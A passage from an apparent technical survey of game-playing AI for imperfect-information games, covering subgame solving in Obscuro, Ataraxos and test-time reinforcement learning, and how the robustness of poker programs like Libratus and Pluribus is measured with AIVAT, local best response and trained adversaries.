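One way to restore safety is to store each solution in the blueprint but use it only in later games, so that the program takes its earlier corrections into account when it solves again. In the example, it switches to tails for the first three numbers it solves, then chooses heads 8% of the time with the fourth, which brings the overall frequency of heads to exactly 50%. The program cannot safely use a solution in the same game it was computed for, because it would choose tails in the first game whichever number came up.

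The other way is to limit where the program solves subgames. Before play, it randomly chooses a group of its information sets that the opponent can all tell apart. It solves subgames only in that group and follows the blueprint elsewhere. In the example, the opponent cannot tell any of the numbers apart, so the program could solve a subgame only once in 100 games.

Zhang and Sandholm also prove a weaker guarantee that needs neither precaution. If the blueprint is an exact equilibrium, no equilibrium strategy for the opponent can beat the new strategy. To exploit it, an opponent has to play a non-equilibrium strategy and risk being exploited in return.

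The experiments used deliberately flawed blueprints and solved a subgame at every information set without either precaution. With payoffs scaled to lie between −1 and 1, exploitability fell from 0.0124 to 0.0015 in Kuhn poker, from 0.181 to 0.125 in Liar's Dice, and from 0.0207 to 0.0191 in Leduc poker. It fell in all nine tests on ordinary games and their variants, and rose only in a version of matching pennies designed to cause problems, from 0.0013 to 0.0098. These results suggest that overcorrection is uncommon, but all the games were small enough to solve outright.

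*Opponent-Limited Online Search for Imperfect Information Games* (Liu, Fu and colleagues, 2023) later introduced a safe version of the method. Zhang and Sandholm decided against using it in their program because it keeps the strategy close to the blueprint, which is a serious handicap when the blueprint is poor.

### Obscuro

Obscuro (2025) was the first program to play Fog of War chess better than the best humans. It has no blueprint for the whole game. On each move, it starts with the strategy and search tree from its previous move and proceeds as follows:

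1. It lists every position consistent with what it has seen, usually no more than a million.
2. It drops a position from the old tree if it knows that the opponent knows that Obscuro has ruled it out.
3. If the tree contains fewer than 256 of the positions on its list, it adds others at random. It assumes that the opponent would know the exact position in each of these.
4. It solves the resulting game with a form of CFR and extends the tree at the same time, until its time runs out. Stockfish, an ordinary chess program, estimates the value of each new position as if both players could see the whole board.

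Unlike the 2021 method, Obscuro can also change its own strategy in positions that it has ruled out but the opponent has not. This helps it plan longer bluffs. The full program scored 58% against a version without this ability.

Stockfish gives each position only one value, which can mislead a search in a game with hidden information. Zhang and Sandholm argued in 2021 that a deep search partly makes up for this, because the opponent has more chances to respond before the search stops. With five seconds per move, Obscuro searched an average of 10.7 moves ahead, counting each player's moves separately.

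Obscuro builds the resolving and Max-margin gadgets on the same tree, so it can switch between them repeatedly during a search as its strategy becomes safe or unsafe. With resolving, it always plays its most probable move, while with Max-margin it may randomize among up to three. A version that randomized more freely scored 30% against the full program. Kubíček and colleagues write that the principles of their equilibrium refinement also apply to knowledge-limited subgames, so the refinement might give Obscuro another way to choose among safe strategies.

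Obscuro scored 85% in 1,000 games against the 2021 program. It won 97 of 100 games against people of varying skill, and 16 of 20 against the top-ranked player, who could study the first ten games overnight before playing the rest. The 2021 program had lost 9–1 to the top player of its time. Obscuro ran on a six-core desktop computer for its games against people.

Obscuro keeps only one of the theoretical guarantees behind the poker agents, which is convergence. Zhang and Sandholm prove that its way of growing the tree would reach an equilibrium of any finite two-player zero-sum game, given unlimited time. The safety guarantee has no clear meaning for Obscuro because it has no full-game blueprint to compare with. Its exploitability is unknown. Within the search tree, the players could typically gain about half a pawn by switching to best responses, but this figure relies on Stockfish's estimates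 and leaves out every position that the search ignored.

### Ataraxos

Stratego has much more hidden information than Fog of War chess. Each player secretly arranges 40 pieces in one of more than 10^33 possible ways, too many for any program to list, and a piece's type stays hidden until it fights an enemy piece. *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues, 2025) describes Ataraxos, the first program to beat a top human player at the game.

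Ataraxos learned from 163 million games against itself, making moves more likely if they led to wins. With hidden information, this kind of training tends to cycle through strategies, like a rock-paper-scissors player who keeps switching to whatever would have won the last round. To dampen the cycles, the training also pulls the strategy towards random play. Both the pull and the updates to the strategy become smaller over time.

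A second network learned to predict the opponent's hidden pieces. Before each move, Ataraxos uses it to sample possible arrangements. It then tries each candidate move and simulates the next 40 moves, playing both sides itself. Finally, it chooses the move probabilities π that maximize

average value of π − 0.02 × KL(π, trained strategy) − 0.002 × KL(π, random play),

where KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are. Suppose there are two moves, equally likely under both the trained strategy and random play. If the search values one of them 0.01 higher, its probability rises to about 61%. If the difference is 0.05, it rises to about 91%.

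This search scales well because it considers only Ataraxos's current situation. Much like unsafe subgame solving, it has no gadget game and assumes that the opponent has played and will play as Ataraxos would. The first penalty limits how far the search can rely on that assumption. The trained strategy had an Elo rating of 2,095 without search and 2,218 with it. Removing the first penalty lowered the rating to 1,733, because the search exploited quirks of Ataraxos's own play that other opponents did not share.

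The theory behind the search comes from Sokota, Farina and colleagues (2023), in *The Update-Equivalence Framework for Decision-Time Planning*. They prove that a similar update improves play in fully cooperative games. For two-player zero-sum games, they rely on experiments in which repeated updates converged. There is therefore no proof that Ataraxos's search is safe, and its published evaluation reports ratings and match results but not exploitability.

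Ataraxos played 20 games over three weeks against its main opponent, the four-time Stratego world champion Pim Niemeijer, winning 15, losing one and drawing four. Niemeijer knew that the program would not adapt to him, so he could safely repeat a trick, and he earned an extra $100 for each win. At the 2025 world championship, Ataraxos won 38 of 40 demonstration games against attendees. Training cost less than $8,000, compared with an estimated $3 million or more for DeepNash, DeepMind's earlier Stratego program. DeepNash had lost to most of the highest-ranked players it met at the 2023 championship.

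A version for Barrage, a form of Stratego with eight pieces per player, won all four of its 50-game series against three leading players. The closest was the first of two against Niemeijer, which it won 26–21 with three draws while playing without search. It used search in the second and won 31–14 with five draws, although he had had 50 games to study its style.

Match records are also the main evidence for a newer program that plays Generals.io, a real-time strategy game with hidden information. *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (Straka, Lisý and Schmid, 2026) reports that the program beat the two strongest human players 189–67 and 32–18.

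### Test-time reinforcement learning

Ataraxos updates its strategy only once per move, which limits how much the search can improve it. The program that Kubicek and colleagues described in August 2026 keeps training throughout the search and brings back the resolving gadget. It never builds a table of the subgame but repeats these steps:

1. A belief network generates a possible sequence of earlier moves, which determines a starting position. Its training corrects for the opponent's usual habits, as the gadget game requires.
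2. A small temporary network decides whether the opponent enters the subgame or declines.
3. The program plays the game out from the starting position and estimates the value of entering. For declining, it uses the value that the original network assigns to the blueprint.
4. It updates both networks. The less likely the opponent is to enter, the smaller the change to the program's main strategy.

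Max-margin would be difficult to add because its opponent chooses among all the information sets at the start of the subgame, and the program doesn't know how many there are. In resolving, the opponent chooses between only two actions.

The safety proof for resolving does not strictly apply, because the program estimates the fixed payoffs and has only seconds to train.

In Kubicek and colleagues' version of unsafe solving, the penalty for moving away from the blueprint also limits exploitability. If the program solves the whole game this way, its exploitability is at most

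ε + *R*√(4ε/η),

where ε is the blueprint's exploitability, *R* is the largest payoff and η is the weight of the penalty. With ε = 0.01, *R* = 1 and η = 0.2, the limit is about 0.46, or 46 times the blueprint's exploitability.

The researchers measured exploitability in small games. In larger ones, they played the program against blueprints from separate training runs, and gave those blueprints the same extra computing time for further training. The program won more than 80% of its games in Battleship. All the versions that kept training during play did better than the researchers' implementation of Ataraxos's single update. In knowledge-limited subgames, however, extra computing time seemed to make the results worse.

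After every game, Kubicek and colleagues reset the network to the blueprint, because changes made for one situation had damaged its play in others. The program therefore cannot yet use Zhang and Sandholm's 2021 proposal to restore safety by storing its solutions in the blueprint.

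## What the matches and measurements show about robustness

Matches between programs are a poor guide to how close either one is to an equilibrium. Moravčík and colleagues give the example of rock-paper-scissors, where the equilibrium strategy only ties on average with a player who almost always chooses rock, so a match between them would not show how easily the rock player can be beaten.

A win rate is a program's average result against particular opponents. Over enough hands, it can show that the program beats them, but not how much a different opponent could win. Exploitability accounts for every possible opponent, but researchers can calculate it exactly only in small games, such as the shortened forms of hold'em used to test Libratus's methods. In the full game, they can search for a counter-strategy that beats a fixed program. If they find one, its winnings are a lower bound on the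 program's exploitability. A failed search may mean that the program is hard to exploit or that the search was too weak.

### Libratus against Baby Tartanian8

Brown and Sandholm first tested Libratus against Baby Tartanian8, their earlier program. The table shows Libratus's win rates with 95% confidence intervals.

| Version of Libratus | Win rate (mbb/h) |
|---|---|
| Blueprint only | −8 ± 15 |
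| Blueprint with post-processing | +18 ± 21 |
| Nested subgame solving, only bet sizes in Baby Tartanian8's model | +59 ± 28 |
| Full nested subgame solving | +63 ± 28 |

Post-processing removes actions that a strategy takes only rarely, since CFR may not have had time to eliminate them. Brown and Sandholm report that this tends to improve results against programs that don't adapt, but also makes play more predictable and therefore more exploitable. For example, if post-processing removes a strategy's occasional bluffs in some situation, an opponent who notices can safely fold medium-strength hands to every bet there. The full version of Libratus did not use post-processing in the last two betting rounds.

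Nested subgame solving improved the blueprint's result by about 70 mbb/h. Baby Tartanian8 rounds unfamiliar bets, so it can handle some bet sizes badly. The version of Libratus in the third row of the table avoided those sizes and still won by 59 mbb/h, so exploiting them was not the main reason Libratus won.

Baby Tartanian8's win in the 2016 competition does not show that it is robust. Its designers had simplified its strategy to fit the competition's disk space limit, using a form of post-processing called purification. Lisý and Bowling (2016), in *Equilibrium Approximation Quality of Current No-Limit Poker Bots*, therefore expect it to be highly exploitable.

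### The Libratus match

The four specialists, Jason Les, Dong Kim, Daniel McAulay and Jimmy Chou, played 120,000 hands against Libratus over 20 days. Libratus won by 147 mbb/h, or $1,766,250 in play money, and beat each player individually.

Brown and Sandholm give a p-value of 0.0002 to give a sense of how much luck affects the game. The calculation assumes that the hands were independent and identically distributed, which was not strictly true because both sides changed their play during the match. The p-value implies a standard error of about 40 mbb/h, which would have to be almost twice as large for the result to lose significance at the usual 5% level.

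The four players shared a prize pool of $200,000. Each was guaranteed $20,000, and each player's share of the other $120,000 depended on how much better they did than the worst of the four. This rewarded good play, but the four would have received the same total whether or not they beat Libratus.

The four professionals worked together to find weaknesses in Libratus. Engadget's *How an AI took down four world-class poker pros* (2017) reports that they studied records of its hands every night and had cut its lead to about $50,000 after six days. They then tried reraising with every hand, using a bet size that they thought Libratus handled badly. The plan failed and they fell further behind, though Les and Kim said they had also been unlucky. In Carnegie Mellon University's announcement, *Carnegie Mellon Artificial Intelligence Beats Top Poker Pros*, Sandholm said the players also became more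 aggressive early in the hand. The announcement attributes this to a wish to avoid the later rounds, where Libratus solved subgames.

This is strong evidence that human experts could not easily exploit Libratus. However, its self-improver added responses to the players' favorite bet sizes overnight, so they were not playing against a fixed strategy. The players also lacked the statistics displays they normally use online, so, according to McAulay, they were never sure whether Libratus was really folding less.

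Luck made it harder for the four players to tell whether a trick worked. Together they played about 6,000 hands a day. If the standard error was about 40 mbb/h for the whole match, it was about 180 mbb/h for a single day, so a trick that improved their results by 200 mbb/h would not have stood out clearly in one day's winnings.

### The two Pluribus experiments

Brown and Sandholm tested Pluribus in two formats. In one, five professionals played at a table with one copy of the program. In the other, a single professional played against five copies. All the participants had won more than $1 million at poker.

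| Format | Hands | Pluribus's win rate (mbb/h) | Standard error | One-tailed p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five humans, one Pluribus | 10,000 | 47.7 | 25.0 | 0.028 |
| One human, five copies of Pluribus | 10,000 | 32.7 | 14.9 | 0.014 |
| Darren Elias only | 5,000 | 40.2 | 21.9 | 0.033 |
| Chris Ferguson only | 5,000 | 25.2 | 20.2 | 0.106 |

In the format with one human, the figures are the human's losses per hand. All the results are corrected for luck. They are also calculated as if hands were independent, which Brown and Sandholm acknowledge may not be exactly true, since people can adjust their play.

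The first result is less certain than the Libratus result. Its two-sided 95% confidence interval runs from about −1 to +97 mbb/h, just including zero. The participants played 13 hands beyond the planned 10,000, and counting those hands would have raised the average to 50.9 mbb/h.

In the first experiment, 13 professionals played over 12 days, five at a time. Brown and Sandholm suggest that Pluribus's relatively steady results mean the players could not find weaknesses to exploit. But the players had less opportunity to look for them than Libratus's opponents did. Brown and Sandholm asked them not to mention the experiment to anyone during it, so they could not pool their discoveries. The players knew which seat was Pluribus, but their pay of between $0.40 and $1.60 per hand depended on their results against the whole table, so winning money from a weaker human paid as well as exploiting a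 flaw in the program.

Elias and Ferguson each received $2,000, and the one who did better against Pluribus received another $2,000. Each faced five copies of the same fixed strategy, so all five opponents would have shared any weakness. The copies could not deliberately cooperate, because Pluribus has no information about who its opponents are.

Neither experiment tested how much several opponents could win by colluding against Pluribus. The rules of poker forbid collusion, and Brown and Sandholm also told the players in the first experiment not to collude.

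### How AIVAT corrects for luck

Pluribus lost chips in the first experiment. Kim and Sandholm (2026) give its uncorrected result as −70 mbb/h, with a standard error of 88, in *Heuristic Pathologies and Further Variance Reduction via Uncertainty Propagation*. The positive result comes from AIVAT, a statistical method developed to evaluate players when luck has a large effect (Burch, Schmid and colleagues, 2016, *AIVAT*).

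AIVAT corrects for luck in three ways:

- **The cards.** It subtracts an estimate of how much each card helped or hurt the program, compared with the average over all the cards that could have been dealt.
- **The program's random choices.** It makes the same correction whenever the program chooses an action at random.
- **The program's own hand.** Opponents cannot see the program's cards, so they would have acted the same way if it had held different ones and made the same bets. AIVAT therefore averages the result over all the hands the program might have held, weighted by how likely it was to play each of them that way.

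Suppose a program bets 25% of the time and checks 75% of the time, and estimates that betting is worth $300 and checking $100. The weighted average is $150. If it bets, AIVAT subtracts $150 from the final result. If it checks, AIVAT adds $50. These corrections average zero, since 0.25 × (−150) + 0.75 × 50 = 0. They would still average zero if the estimates were wrong, but accurate estimates remove more of the luck. AIVAT cannot correct for the humans' random choices because nobody knows their probabilities.

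The AIVAT correction can be large in a short match. Martin Sturc won 515 mbb/h over 3,000 hands against DeepStack, but his AIVAT estimate was a loss of 70 ± 119 mbb/h.

AIVAT made 10,000 hands enough to test Pluribus by reducing the standard error from 88 to 25 mbb/h. Because the standard error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of hands, reaching 25 without AIVAT would have taken about 124,000 hands, or roughly five months at the experiment's pace. In the format with one human, Brown and Sandholm reduced the effect of luck further by replaying each hand with a copy of Pluribus in the human's seat and comparing the two results.

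The estimates must be fixed before anyone sees the results. By fitting estimates to the Pluribus hands after they were published, Kim and Sandholm could make all 14 players appear to win more than 2,000 mbb/h at once, which is impossible in a zero-sum game. With other estimates, they could make any player appear to be a clear winner or a clear loser. They stress that Brown and Sandholm's results were correct.

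Kim and Sandholm did not have Pluribus's action probabilities, so they could correct only for the luck of the cards. Their estimates of its win rate ranged from −98 to −22 mbb/h, with standard errors of 75 to 99. The estimates are too imprecise to confirm or contradict the original result.

### Local best response

AIVAT makes a measured win rate more precise, but that rate still applies only to the opponents who played. Lisý and Bowling developed local best response to look for a program's weaknesses directly. This test opponent has access to the program's strategy but not to the cards the program currently holds. Tests with it found no weakness in DeepStack or Modicum.

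After each of the program's actions, local best response uses Bayes' rule to update the probability of every hand the program might have. It then compares its own options on the assumption that neither player will bet again. If there is no bet to call, the estimated value of betting *b* chips is

*F* × pot + (1 − *F*) × [*w*(pot + *b*) − (1 − *w*)*b*],

where *F* is the probability that the program folds and *w* is the chance of beating the hands that don't fold. Suppose the pot is $100 and a $100 bet would make the program fold 60% of the time. If local best response would win 20% of the time when called, betting is worth 0.6 × $100 + 0.4 × (0.2 × $200 − 0.8 × $100) = $44. If checking gives it a 30% chance of winning the pot, checking is worth $30, so it bets.

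Local best response follows the rules of poker, so it cannot win more on average than a worst-case opponent. Lisý and Bowling tested it against four competition programs and a larger program that did not group hands but modeled only pot-sized and all-in bets. The table shows how much local best response won, in mbb/h, depending on which actions it could take.

| Program | Fold and call only | Also pot-sized and all-in bets in the last two rounds | 56 actions in the last two rounds |
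|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperborean 2013 | 1,048 ± 68 | 4,040 ± 147 | 5,062 ± 152 |
| Hyperborean 2014 | 721 ± 56 | 3,852 ± 141 | 4,675 ± 152 |
| Slumbot 2016 | 522 ± 50 | 4,020 ± 115 | 3,763 ± 104 |
| Act1 2016 | 407 ± 47 | 2,597 ± 140 | 3,302 ± 122 |
| No card grouping | −424 ± 37 | −536 ± 87 | 2,403 ± 87 |

In the last two columns, local best response always checked or called in the first two rounds. Each competition program could lose more than 3,180 mbb/h, over four times what it would lose by folding every hand. Yet Slumbot and Act1 had finished second and third in the 2016 competition, where the winner of each match among the top three won by less than 24 mbb/h. Act1 had lost to Slumbot but was harder for local best response to exploit.

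Much of the weakness came from grouping similar hands. Local best response won thousands of mbb/h from the competition programs even when it used common bet sizes that their models almost always included. The program that didn't group hands lost heavily only when its opponent used bet sizes missing from its model.

That program also shows why failing to exploit a strategy proves little about its robustness. Local best response lost to it by 536 mbb/h when limited to pot-sized and all-in bets, but an exact best response limited to the same bets would have won by 90 mbb/h. Local best response often bets too early because it assumes there will be no later betting. Against Slumbot, it won only 763 mbb/h when it could use all 56 actions from the start of the hand, compared with 3,763 mbb/h when it waited until the third round.

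DeepStack did much better than any of these programs, winning between 383 and 775 mbb/h from local best response across four settings. Moravčík and colleagues included settings with 56 actions in the second or third round, which tested DeepStack against many bet sizes missing from its search. In a setting aimed at the second round, where DeepStack relies most on its neural networks, local best response lost 602 ± 214 mbb/h. DeepStack clearly lacked the large, simple weaknesses of the older programs, but a more sophisticated opponent might still find others.

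Brown and Sandholm's main papers on Libratus and Pluribus report no local-best-response result for either program. Lisý and Bowling's test can work with programs that solve subgames, but it requires roughly one more subgame solution for each bet size it considers. This would have taken a lot of computation for Libratus, which needed a supercomputer to play. Outside researchers cannot easily run the test because Brown and Sandholm did not release the code, citing the risk to commercial poker. The programs' win rates therefore remain the strongest evidence for the complete programs.

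### Trained adversaries in other games

High win rates have hidden serious weaknesses in other games. Brown and Sandholm noted in 2019 that programs had beaten top players at Dota 2 and StarCraft 2, but that people learned to beat them with more experience. Go is a clearer example. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained an adversary that won more than 97% of its games against KataGo, a superhuman program. The adversary did not play Go well in general but won by leading KataGo into serious blunders, and human experts could learn the method. Tseng and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defenses: training on hand-built examples of the attack, repeated training against new adversaries, and a different network design. Some stopped the known attacks, but newly trained adversaries beat all three. Libratus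 and Pluribus have not faced a comparable published test, so their records against professionals cannot rule out a similar weakness.

### Measurements from 2025 and 2026

Recent work on poker agents still relies mostly on win rates. *GTO Wizard Benchmark* (2026) offers researchers GTO Wizard AI, a strong commercial program, as a standard opponent. In 2022, GTO Wizard AI beat Slumbot by 194 ± 41 mbb/h over 150,000 hands. *SpinGPT* (2025) reports that a language model trained for three-player poker tournaments beat Slumbot by 134 ± 129 mbb/h over 30,000 heads-up hands.

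*PokerSkill* (2026) tested general-purpose language models against GTO Wizard AI, using AIVAT. GPT-5.5 lost by 132 mbb/h (standard error 25) with an ordinary prompt and by 57 mbb/h (standard error 21) with a library of written poker advice. Both losses are smaller than Slumbot's, but this does not show that GPT-5.5 is less exploitable than Slumbot, because GTO Wizard AI was not searching for GPT-5.5's weaknesses.

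Some researchers do search for counter-strategies. *Regularized policy gradient with learned mixtures of Gaussians* (2026) uses local best response to test a hold'em agent trained for four days on a graphics processor. The test opponent can only fold, call, bet the pot or go all-in, and it starts choosing among these actions in the third round. *PokaiTrainer* (2026) applies a similar test to agents that play Pokémon battles. One agent broke even against fixed opponents, but local best response could exploit it no matter how it selected its moves.

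*Beyond Reasoning* (2025) describes a search for an agent's weaknesses that also works with more than two players. The researchers froze Solly, their agent for the bluffing game Liar's Poker, and trained a neural network to beat it. For the three-player version, they trained a separate network for each seat, and each played against two frozen copies of Solly. Against more advanced versions of Solly, the network's average winnings fell to about 0.25 units per round. A similar test of Pluribus would show whether one trained opponent could beat five copies of it. Elias and Ferguson each played 5,000 hands against five copies and could not beat them.
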